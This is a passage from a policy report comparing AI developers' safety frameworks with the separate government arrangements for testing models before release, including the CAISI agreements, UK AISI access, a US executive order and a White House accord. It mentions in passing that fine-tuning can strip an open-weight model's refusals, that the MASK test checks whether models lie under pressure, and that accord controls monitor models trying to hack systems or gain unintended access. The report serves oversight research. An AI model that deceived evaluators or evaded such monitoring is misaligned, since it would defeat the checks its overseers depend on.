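In it, xAI makes its own safety evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". The company may also consider "human expert red-teaming", but it doesn't say whether the experts would come from outside the company. It will release a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", but it doesn't say who determines this. Employees called risk owners are responsible for particular risks, but xAI names no officer or committee that approves a release.

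xAI's framework mentions government agencies as possible users. To reduce risk, xAI may offer a model's full functionality only to "trusted parties, partners, and government agencies". An agency with that access could learn a lot about the model, perhaps before the public could use it, but the clause doesn't provide for the agency to test the model or report its findings. After a serious incident, xAI will give the authorities a copy of its report if the law requires it to, which adds nothing to its existing legal duties.

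The previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, said more about outsiders. xAI said it "may also" give external red teams or "appropriate government agencies" unredacted versions of its publications, which might include test results and figures on how much of its code its models wrote. It said it worked with "a variety of governmental bodies", among others, to find the steps at which safeguards could best block someone making a weapon, and it credited NIST, CAISI's parent body, with helping to identify those steps for biological and chemical weapons. It also said it might notify law enforcement of an imminent threat if it judged this warranted.

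The June version omits all of these passages. xAI did not promise government testing in any of them, and it may still be doing some of what they described. It also has a separate testing agreement with CAISI, which the framework does not mention. But a reader of the June version would not learn that governments had helped shape xAI's safeguards.

xAI has also removed its numerical limits. The December version allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The June version refers to "risk tiers" and "safety margins" without giving numbers. If a government tester had found a model answering one restricted question in ten, the model would have failed the December limit, but under the June version xAI could reply that it considers the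 risk acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute complained that no procedure at xAI connected a breach of a threshold to a decision on deployment. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its complaint concerns the December version, in which xAI also allowed itself to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed a poor test result. The June version partly answers the complaint by making acceptable risk a condition of going ahead, but without the numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI has met that condition.

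### Microsoft: outside evaluators, chosen by insiders

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) is more definite about outside testing. Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks for general skills such as reasoning and software engineering. It runs these during pre-training, after each main stage of training, before deployment, and at least every six months after that. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, for which Microsoft writes, "We engage qualified third parties to conduct evaluations".

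This wording is firmer than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's on outside testing, but the rest of the sentence weakens it by requiring only that the involvement suit "the risk profile of the model". Microsoft explains that this sometimes means giving the evaluators access through an API, which lets them send the model requests without holding its files. At other times it means "a review of testing conducted internally", in which the evaluators would read Microsoft's results without running the model themselves.

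Experts inside Microsoft who are independent of the model's development team decide whether to involve outsiders. This separation is sensible, since the people who built a model may be the most eager to release it, but the decision stays within the company. A government institute could qualify as a third party if it met Microsoft's security standards, but the clause doesn't mention one. Microsoft's separate agreement with CAISI is a firmer basis for government testing.

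Outside findings could affect a release under Microsoft's rules. Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and a model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before deployment. Microsoft says "we will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. An outside evaluator who repeatedly got past the safeguards would have evidence for a pause, but Microsoft would have to be convinced by it.

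The rating can also depend on what other companies have released, because Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models". This can lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described, and an open-weight release makes it worse because the model remains available for comparison permanently.

Microsoft also screens another company's model if it trains that model further (fine-tunes it) with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It separately screens any model covered by frontier AI laws such as the EU AI Act. If Microsoft adapts another company's model only lightly, a government would normally have to ask the original developer for early access.

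### Amazon, NVIDIA and the smaller developers

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Thresholds for three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Under it, Amazon assesses models before deployment and does not deploy one that exceeds a threshold without appropriate safeguards. In the text METR quoted in December 2025, when a model crosses a threshold "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards", which makes the people who built the model responsible for making it safe. METR found conditions for halting deployment in the framework but none for halting development. That omission matters most for automated AI research, where the danger can arise during internal deployment.

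Amazon thanks METR for commenting on the framework, which is a much smaller role than testing a model.

NVIDIA instead grades a model's risk by its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. METR found conditions for halting development in NVIDIA's framework, but no capability thresholds, no conditions for halting deployment and no timetable for evaluations. A promise of government access needs a trigger, such as a model crossing a threshold or a test due before launch. NVIDIA's framework, as METR describes it, has no such trigger, though NVIDIA could promise access in a separate agreement.

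The frameworks of Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic differ widely. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, had all nine elements that METR looked for in December 2025, including thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous and conditions for halting both development and deployment. Cohere, a Canadian company, had no conditions for halting either, and focuses more on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination than on catastrophes. South Korea's Naver had conditions for halting deployment but no thresholds. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, had thresholds but no conditions for halting deployment. It commits to developing tests for dangerous capabilities "based on input from relevant experts, prior to deploying frontier coding models". The experts would help design the tests, but Magic doesn't specify in this clause who will run them.

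### Developers without a full framework

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published safety frameworks by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute urged all three to publish one. It also urged the French developer Mistral to publish a "full" framework, but did not state that Mistral had none, so Mistral may have published a partial one.

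Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, were among the first sixteen companies to sign the Seoul Commitments. Nearly sixteen months after the deadline for publishing a framework, the institute was still asking them for one. Other signatories were also late, and in December 2025 at least eight of the twenty had published nothing that METR counted as a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, so they have broken no promise made at Seoul.

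The Future of Life Institute's grades are a poor guide to which companies have a safety framework. xAI had published one and received a D in that category, only slightly better than the D- given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had not. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they work under. China requires developers to register certain AI services before launch, so its government may learn about a model from a company that has made no voluntary promise. Mistral has duties under the EU AI Act.

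The institute's reviewers did not think regulation made a framework unnecessary. They called complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of the most extreme risks. With a published framework, people outside the company, including foreign governments, can also see which results would lead it to hold a model back. Registration may not give them that information. Without a framework, British or American officials have no published threshold to compare with the results of a test on a DeepSeek model.

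### What open weights would require

Once an open-weight model is released, officials in any country can download it and test it without asking permission. A promise of access to such a model is therefore useful only if it covers the period before release.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still block requests, close accounts, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model after launch. A government can also order a model's suspension. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the US Commerce Department did this with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release. Such an order could stop a developer from distributing an open-weight model further, but it could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

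Filters and monitoring also stay on the developer's servers. A model's refusals are part of the downloaded files, but users can weaken them by fine-tuning. Users can also train the model on specialised material to make it more capable than it was at release.

For testing before release to matter, an open-weight developer would have to promise more than the developer of a hosted model. It would have to let testers fine-tune the model, either by giving them the files under secure conditions or by doing the training on their instructions. Testers who could only send the model questions might spend weeks measuring refusals that someone who downloaded the model could remove. The developer would also have to withhold the files until the tests were finished, because a finding after release would change very little. The developer of a hosted model can launch while testing continues and still act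 on a late finding.

The developer would need to say in advance which test results would stop it from releasing the weights. Suppose testers find that a modest amount of extra training lets a model guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer could offer the model only on its own servers, retrain it without the dangerous knowledge, or abandon the release. Unless it has committed to one of these, it could publish the weights anyway. The limit it sets for test results should also include a safety margin, because people will keep finding better ways to use the released weights for years.

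Such a promise would delay releases that researchers and small companies rely on, and the delay would add little safety if an equally dangerous model were already available to download. Meta also argues that open release lets the wider community inspect a model, which improves the science of evaluating risk. That is a fair argument about what researchers can learn for the next model, but inspection after release does not help with a danger they discover in the model they have just downloaded.

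Of these frameworks, Meta's deals with the problem most directly. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it will train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do. When it tests the safeguards of an open-weight model, it will assume attackers "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". Meta may release a model rated high only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. For an open release, those safeguards would have to survive fine-tuning by anyone who downloads the weights, a demanding condition if Meta applies it strictly.

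Meta's own staff would judge whether a model met that condition. The framework does not provide for government testers to repeat the fine-tuning, and it sets no minimum period between the tests and publication. Meta distinguishes a closed release, in which people use the model through its products, from an open release of the weights. It would update its preparedness report if a model moved from one to the other. Releasing each model in closed form first would give governments time to examine it before the irreversible step of publishing the weights, but Meta does not commit to that order.

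The other frameworks cover the problem in less detail. Microsoft says it will repeat its deeper assessment if a deployed model's risks change materially, for example because users can now fine-tune it. xAI says its safeguards take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy" but describes no extra tests for open weights. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published the weights of many of their models, but in June 2026 they had no frameworks in which to make even Meta's promise.

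## How do the promises compare side by side?

Developers use similar words for different promises, so a fair comparison needs the same rule for all of them. The rule below covers only the text of each framework, not agreements with CAISI or UK AISI, legal duties, or promises made elsewhere, such as OpenAI's statement about Astra or Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators.

### The coding rule

Each clause gets a code in five columns:

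- Government's role is what a government gets. From least to most, the codes are none, threat information (the government learns about a danger but not about a particular model), notification, consultation and access. A clause about unnamed "third parties" gives governments no role, but the table mentions it because a government tester might qualify.
- Trigger is the event that brings the clause into play, including any judgement the developer has to make first.
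- Timing is when the clause applies, relative to the model's release.
- Wording is "firm" if the developer will act and leaves itself no way out. It is "qualified" if the developer only aims to act, or will act "as appropriate" or on similar terms, and "optional" if it "may" act. Where a clause and the sentence it belongs to differ, the weaker word decides.
- Effect on release is "binding" if the developer has to wait for an outsider's result, "advisory" if that result feeds into the developer's decision, and "none" otherwise.

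Meta's footnote on threat modelling says the company holds workshops with outside experts "where relevant", and that for certain types of catastrophic risk this "will necessarily include working with government officials". Meta consults the officials, who give advice but don't run the model. A risk of one of those types triggers their involvement, and Meta doesn't tie the workshops to any launch. The footnote doesn't make a release depend on what the officials think.

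The wording is harder to code. Meta decides where a workshop is relevant, and if it holds no workshop, no official attends. The clause counts as "qualified" under the weaker-word rule, though a reader who takes the footnote alone could reasonably call it firm.

The two readers might also disagree about Meta's overall position. Meta promises to give authorities, "as appropriate", a summary of the catastrophic risks of models that its own staff use. The scale ranks consultation above notification because officials contribute something when they are consulted. But an official worried about a particular model would learn more from the summary than from a workshop on dangers in general, so Meta has two rows.

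### The comparison

The rows for Amazon, G42, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver and Magic describe their frameworks as of December 2025. Their codes are based on the quotations and scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026). A dash marks a cell that this evidence doesn't settle or that doesn't apply.

| Developer and version | Government's role | Trigger | Timing | Wording | Effect on release |
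|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Threat information | A model could replace scarce weapons experts | Not stated | Firm | None |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | None named; third parties may test the model | OpenAI sees a need for deeper testing | Before release | Qualified | Advisory |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Notification | A model reaches a critical level and Google judges the risk material and unmitigated | Not stated | Qualified | None |
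| Meta, 2 (April 2026): threat modelling | Consultation | Certain types of catastrophic risk | Not tied to a release | Qualified | None |
| Meta, 2 (April 2026): internal models | Notification | Meta's regular assessment of models its staff use | Can come before release | Qualified | None |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | None named; third parties may test the model or review results | A model shows frontier capabilities and Microsoft's experts choose to involve outsiders | During the deeper assessment | Qualified | Advisory |
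| xAI (June 2026) | None as tester; agencies may be users | xAI's choice | Not stated | Optional | None |
| Amazon | Threat information | – | – | Firm | – |
| G42 | Notification of the UAE government | – | – | Firm | – |
| NVIDIA | Some information sharing | – | – | – | – |
| Cohere | A little information sharing | – | – | – | – |
| Naver | Barely any | – | – | – | – |
| Magic | None | – | – | – | – |
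| Mistral | No full framework (June 2026) | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No framework (June 2026) | – | – | – | – |

No row is coded "access" or "binding". OpenAI and Microsoft come closest to "access" because they allow for outsiders to run the model, but neither has to choose a government as one of them.

The most firmly worded promises are the ones that are easy for developers to keep. Anthropic and Amazon commit to sharing what they know about threats, which takes some staff time but needn't delay a product. Promises to give outsiders access to the model itself are more qualified, probably because testing can take weeks just before a launch and may produce an unwelcome result.

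In every row with a trigger, the developer decides whether the trigger has occurred. A government worried about a model can't trigger any of these clauses by asking.

The timing column is the least informative because none of the coded clauses gives a number of days. Without that number, a government can't plan a test, since it needs staff, computing power and perhaps security clearances ready before the model arrives.

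Three of the rows would look stronger if they described earlier versions of the frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 framework mentioned government access, and until February 2026 Anthropic's policy contained a firm promise to notify the US government. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft of February 2025 committed it to having external red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. By August 2025 xAI had replaced both commitments with weaker "may" clauses, which it dropped in June 2026.

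### How researchers have compared the frameworks

The table covers only the role of governments. Three groups have compared the frameworks more broadly, using quite different methods.

METR's comparison lists which of nine elements each of the twelve policies contains. It gives no scores, so a single sentence on accountability counts as much as a detailed procedure.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it handles moderately well, and 100% on one it could hardly handle better. Tentative wording such as "we may consider"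 scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results.

Total scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI is second at 33%, followed by G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and they accept that a young industry will score badly against practices that other industries developed over decades.

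The paper's "peer ceiling" is a better guide to what is feasible now. It is the score an imaginary company would get by copying the best existing promise on every criterion. The ceiling is 51% in the abstract but 54% in the detailed results and the conclusion. The difference comes from the risk-analysis dimension, where the ceiling is 28% in the summary, the same as OpenAI's own score, but 39% in the detailed results, which combine the best promises. The higher figure follows from the published scores. On either figure, a typical developer could more than double its score by copying promises its competitors have already made.

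The Future of Life Institute gave its evidence to seven specialists, who graded companies only in the areas they knew well. Reviewers judged safety frameworks on four indicators, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

These grades and SaferAI's scores both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute took its four indicators and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI. Only the grading was independent. The studies also covered different versions of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while the institute's evidence extends past Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and Meta's new April framework.

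Rankings further down depend heavily on the scoring method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind. They note that AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments. Other scorecards also count things like safety research and system cards.

Reviews of the frameworks can reach opposite conclusions even on a simple question. METR found provisions on when and how often to test models in nine frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, but Stelling and colleagues gave all three 0% for evaluation frequency. Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular cycle of repeat tests, set by both elapsed time and growth in computing power, while METR also counted promises to test at a certain stage, such as before deployment. METR's looser criterion is at least as useful for a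 government that wants to test a model before launch.

### What the scores show about outside review

None of the 65 criteria covers whether a government may test a model before release. The criteria mention governments mainly as sources of guidance or recipients of information. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0% on seeking guidance from regulators or the public about how much risk to accept, and Google DeepMind scored 10%.

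The criteria on outside review are the nearest substitute. These are the results for eight of them:

| What the criterion asks for | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders confirm that security is good enough | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 10 of 12 |
| Outsiders confirm that safeguards against misuse are good enough | 25% (OpenAI, G42) | 10 of 12 |
| Outsiders check the methods for testing capabilities | 25% (G42, Magic) | 10 of 12 |
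| Outsiders repeat or carry out capability tests | 50% (Anthropic) | 9 of 12 |
| Outsiders repeat or carry out tests of safeguards | 50% (Anthropic) | 10 of 12 |
| The company won't interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% | 12 of 12 |
| External auditors | 90% (G42) | 7 of 12 |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 90% (Anthropic, G42) | 4 of 12 |

Companies score highest on sharing information and hiring auditors, and lowest on letting outsiders check a model or its safeguards. Similarly, the comparison table shows that companies make firm promises about sharing information but not about testing.

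An audit may also reveal little about a model. Anthropic scored 75% for its roughly annual third-party reviews, but these cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic tested a model for biological weapons risk on schedule without considering whether the test was any good.

The researchers acknowledge that SaferAI helped to write the G42 framework it then graded, so G42's high marks need a caveat. An organisation that has advised on a document will tend to find what it looks for when grading it, although G42's score for external auditors has a clear basis in the text, which promises annual external audits. The researchers also suggest caution about companies outside the leading group, which achieved the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, possibly because they face less pressure to carry out what they write.

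Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and found none, so every score on non-interference is 0%. This matters for government testing too, because a company could let an institute examine a model and still insist on approving what the institute publishes.

Some of these scores are now out of date. Anthropic earned its 90% for information sharing partly by promising to notify the US government, a promise it has since dropped. But it might now score above zero on non-interference because of the freedom its current policy gives reviewers of its Risk Reports.

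### What the scores measure

One hypothetical developer writes that it "may involve government experts where appropriate" and gives UK AISI six weeks with every new model. Another writes that it "will give government testers four weeks with every model above our threshold", then gives them only one week before launching its next model. A grader who reads only the frameworks would rate the second developer higher, even though the first gave the government more time with its models.

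Stelling and colleagues describe this limit. They scored only frameworks, not system cards or research papers, because they see frameworks as formal commitments and because companies publish such different amounts of other material. As a result, they may underrate a company that does more than it discloses and overrate one that doesn't follow through on its commitments. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card despite committing to share test results. Without independent audits, they write, outsiders can't tell these companies apart.

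The researchers also acknowledge that they check whether a promise exists, not whether it is a good one. A company can set a precise threshold so high that a dangerous model stays below it, or promise an audit and then hire an unqualified auditor. Scoring also takes judgement. Because reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, the researchers published their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

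They defend this by arguing that companies should put these practices in writing, so a framework that omits them deserves a low score whatever happens in private. That argument is persuasive if the question is what a government can rely on. In the example, the developer that gives UK AISI six weeks could stop next year without breaking its word, and outsiders might not notice. Anyone who knows the dates can see that the developer that promised four weeks and allowed one broke its promise.

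The Future of Life Institute has a similar problem, because it relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. But it also grades companies on risk assessment, where it looks at the testing they have carried out, including tests by outsiders before release. This allows a rough check on whether companies with better frameworks also behave better.

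Companies with better framework grades also tend to have better grades for risk assessment. Meta and xAI trail Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on both measures, and the companies without a full framework all received an F for risk assessment. The three leaders all received a C+ for risk assessment, although their framework grades ranged from B- to C, and the institute put OpenAI slightly ahead for its broader tests and its use of external testers. With only nine companies, and grades that cover much more than government access, this comparison can't show that a better framework causes better testing. It does suggest that framework grades can separate companies that take testing seriously from those that don't, but can't rank the companies at the top.

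Grades may also influence what developers write. Stelling and colleagues hope that a poor public score will lead companies to make firmer commitments, but they recognise that it may instead encourage strong promises made for reputation. The law may encourage weaker wording. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer can reduce its exposure to fines by changing "will" to "may", but this would lower its score.

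## What do the separate agreements with governments add?

None of the frameworks gives a government the right to test a model before release, but British and American officials have tested unreleased models under separate arrangements with the companies. Most of the terms are not public. In June 2026 President Trump added a voluntary testing scheme, and in September six companies signed an accord with him on how they would regulate themselves.

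### The American testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI and now CAISSI, signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced that the institute would get each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with UK AISI. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

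This is access in the full sense, which no framework promises. But the agreements don't appear to give the centre any say over release. It can suggest improvements, and the company decides what to do about them.

The scope of the agreements may have narrowed since 2024. NIST described the first two as covering safety research, testing and evaluation, but its May 2026 announcement was about "national security testing". Tests for hacking or biological weapons fit both descriptions, while a test of whether a model deceives its users fits less easily under national security. However, the wording of an announcement is weak evidence of what testers are allowed to do.

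The agreements do not appear to be public. NIST did not define a "major" new model in its 2024 announcement, so a company might withhold a model it regards as a small update. No public document seems to set a minimum testing period or specify whether a company can block publication of an unfavourable result. Such a right would matter a lot, because SaferAI's researchers found no framework in which a company promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

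The terms for leaving are just as unclear. NIST calls the centre's agreements voluntary, which suggests that a company could end one without penalty, but any notice period is unknown. The first two agreements appear to have outlasted the Biden order behind the institute, a change of president and two changes of the institute's name.

Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA have no publicly known testing agreement with the centre, and neither do Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The centre could have unannounced agreements, but if Meta has none, that is the most worrying gap among the American companies, because Meta sometimes considers publishing a model's weights.

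### Britain's arrangements

UK AISI also depends on companies' goodwill. Leading developers voluntarily let it test their latest models before release, which it does regularly, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a Politico story. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee in autumn 2026 that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

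He also acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had offered the model only to a group of American organisations, apparently because the White House had asked it to let the US government test new models before UK AISI saw them.

De Zoete wrote that relationships of trust allow the institute to test a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, but he did not claim that it sees every important model. Relying on trust lets testers and engineers agree on the details for each model without lawyers renegotiating a contract each time. But the length of access, the control of publication and the terms for withdrawal do not appear to be public in Britain either, so when a company withholds a model, outsiders can't point to a term it has broken.

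Parliament at least learned from the letter that the government had received one model and had not received another. The US government discloses less about its new scheme.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The decision alarmed Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump called off a first signing ceremony for an AI safety order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. On 2 June he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

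The order gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to set up a testing scheme. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that they had to design classified tests of a model's hacking ability and choose the level of ability that makes a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers.

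Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. If it is, the government asks for access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners". These partners include companies that run critical infrastructure, and early access lets them strengthen their defences before attackers have similar tools.

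Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to banks and power companies on 1 November and to the public on 1 December. Government testers could have it from 2 October, almost two months before the public launch. If the developer instead releases the model straight to the public, the testers have 30 days at most before launch.

The phrase "up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a company that allows five days has still done what the order describes. The limit was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also found that the signed order added the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, to the officials who must be consulted. The published accounts do not yet make clear how the scheme fits with the centre's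 existing agreements.

Earlier American policy identified powerful models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Jenner & Block point out that the order may signal a move away from that. A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly, since a small model can be good at hacking. But a developer knows how much computing power it has used and can work out in advance whether a rule based on it applies, whereas it may have to ask if the rule relies on a classified benchmark.

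The scheme also covers much less than the safety frameworks do. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure what a model could do in a cyberattack. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered model on that basis. Government testers could still get access to such a model if its developer had signed an agreement with CAISI.

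The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer may decline to take part, or may take part and release the model whatever the testers find.

### The NSA's role

Under the order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and makes the final decision on whether a particular model meets it. Iris Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that under this arrangement no outsider can catch a mistake, such as a benchmark that misses an important kind of attack.

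Liu proposes giving the assessment to research centres that the Defense Department already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure buildings and experience in cybersecurity, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Her proposal would take up some of the short 30-day window, but it would add a second opinion without making the tests public.

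The NSA may want more than the order provides. The order asks developers only for covered models, but in August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). He did not disclose which companies were taking part, and no company has publicly agreed to give access to all its models.

The NSA is a natural choice for judging hacking ability, because its own staff break into foreign systems. For the same reason, a company may worry that an unreleased model will end up with officials who want to use it. The order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. A company would want to check, among other things, whether the framework's text stops the agency from using a model in its own operations.

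### A framework outsiders cannot read

A White House official said that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Three days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) in Fortune called the current draft, so the text may not have been final. She reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

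The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. Sam Altman voluntarily disclosed that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, and called the process "productive".

The framework does not appear to have been published since. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The White House science office soon released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly everything of substance was blacked out, and he could learn little more than the names of two officials.

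Protect Democracy then agreed to a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused that too, withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through the accompanying index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its account is detailed and its page counts add up.

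The index is the best public evidence of what the scheme consists of. It lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which supports the official's claim that the agencies met their deadline. It also lists a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on the scheme's legal authority.

The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September. They name the trusted partners whom the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. So officials were approving early users at least five weeks before the date on the framework. The government says it drew these partners from confidential customer lists, which means companies had been telling it who their customers were. The index does not name the companies or models, or say how long any government test lasted.

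### The arguments over secrecy

The White House argues that national security tests can contain classified information. This is a strong argument for keeping the benchmark itself secret. A published test would show foreign governments which kinds of attack worry the NSA most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping customer lists and unreleased products from competitors, and they might not volunteer a model if the public could then request the paperwork.

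It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework have to be secret. The government claims that disclosing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it cannot separate out any part for release. But a White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* had earlier said that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. That sounds like a preference for keeping at least the unclassified parts private.

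Protect Democracy's main objection, made by Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, is that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress. The index gives some support to the claim about customers, because officials did clear particular partners for early access. It contains no sign that officials refused anyone permission to release a model, and the order gives them no authority to refuse it.

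Companies may not feel free to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In June the Commerce Department had suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, which gives companies a good reason to cooperate even though no clause requires it. Such pressure may get testers more access than a published promise would, but officials can apply it unevenly, and secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect.

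Secrecy may also favour large companies, because the firms that previewed the framework know what the government will ask for and can prepare. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that groups on both the left and the right wanted the text published. According to Allen, the framework applies only to models whose code the developer keeps private. If so, it does not cover open-source models, whose release nobody can reverse.

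The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has asked for the framework on the narrower ground that the public should know how the government interprets the law. The White House could satisfy much of this demand by publishing the length of access, the rules for choosing partners, the protections for companies and the consequences of a bad result, while keeping the benchmark classified. Liu similarly suggests that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Until such terms are public, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that gives the NSA five days with a model has kept its side of the arrangement.

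### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the companies as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", and it does not seem to have any legal force.

The companies committed themselves to what the text calls "four layers of controls and audits". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets them out:

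- Internal controls track models both in training and in use, watching for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They are also meant to keep models from hacking into systems or gaining access that nobody intended.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work properly.
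- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

None of the four layers gives a government access to a model before or after release. The third layer involves an outside auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not set up a government-appointed one or prescribe a testing method. A company could perhaps ask a government institute to do the job, but it could equally hire a consultancy.

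The auditor's task also differs from a government tester's. An auditor might confirm that a company's monitoring catches a model trying to break into another system, but not find out how much the model could help someone build a weapon. The Accord has an advantage in timing because the controls apply during training, which a government test just before launch would come too late to cover. But the published accounts mention no duty to hold back a model while the auditor finishes.

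The companies that signed the Accord are not the same ones that have agreed to government testing:

| Developer | Announced testing agreement with CAISI | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Yes (Google) |
| xAI | May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | No |
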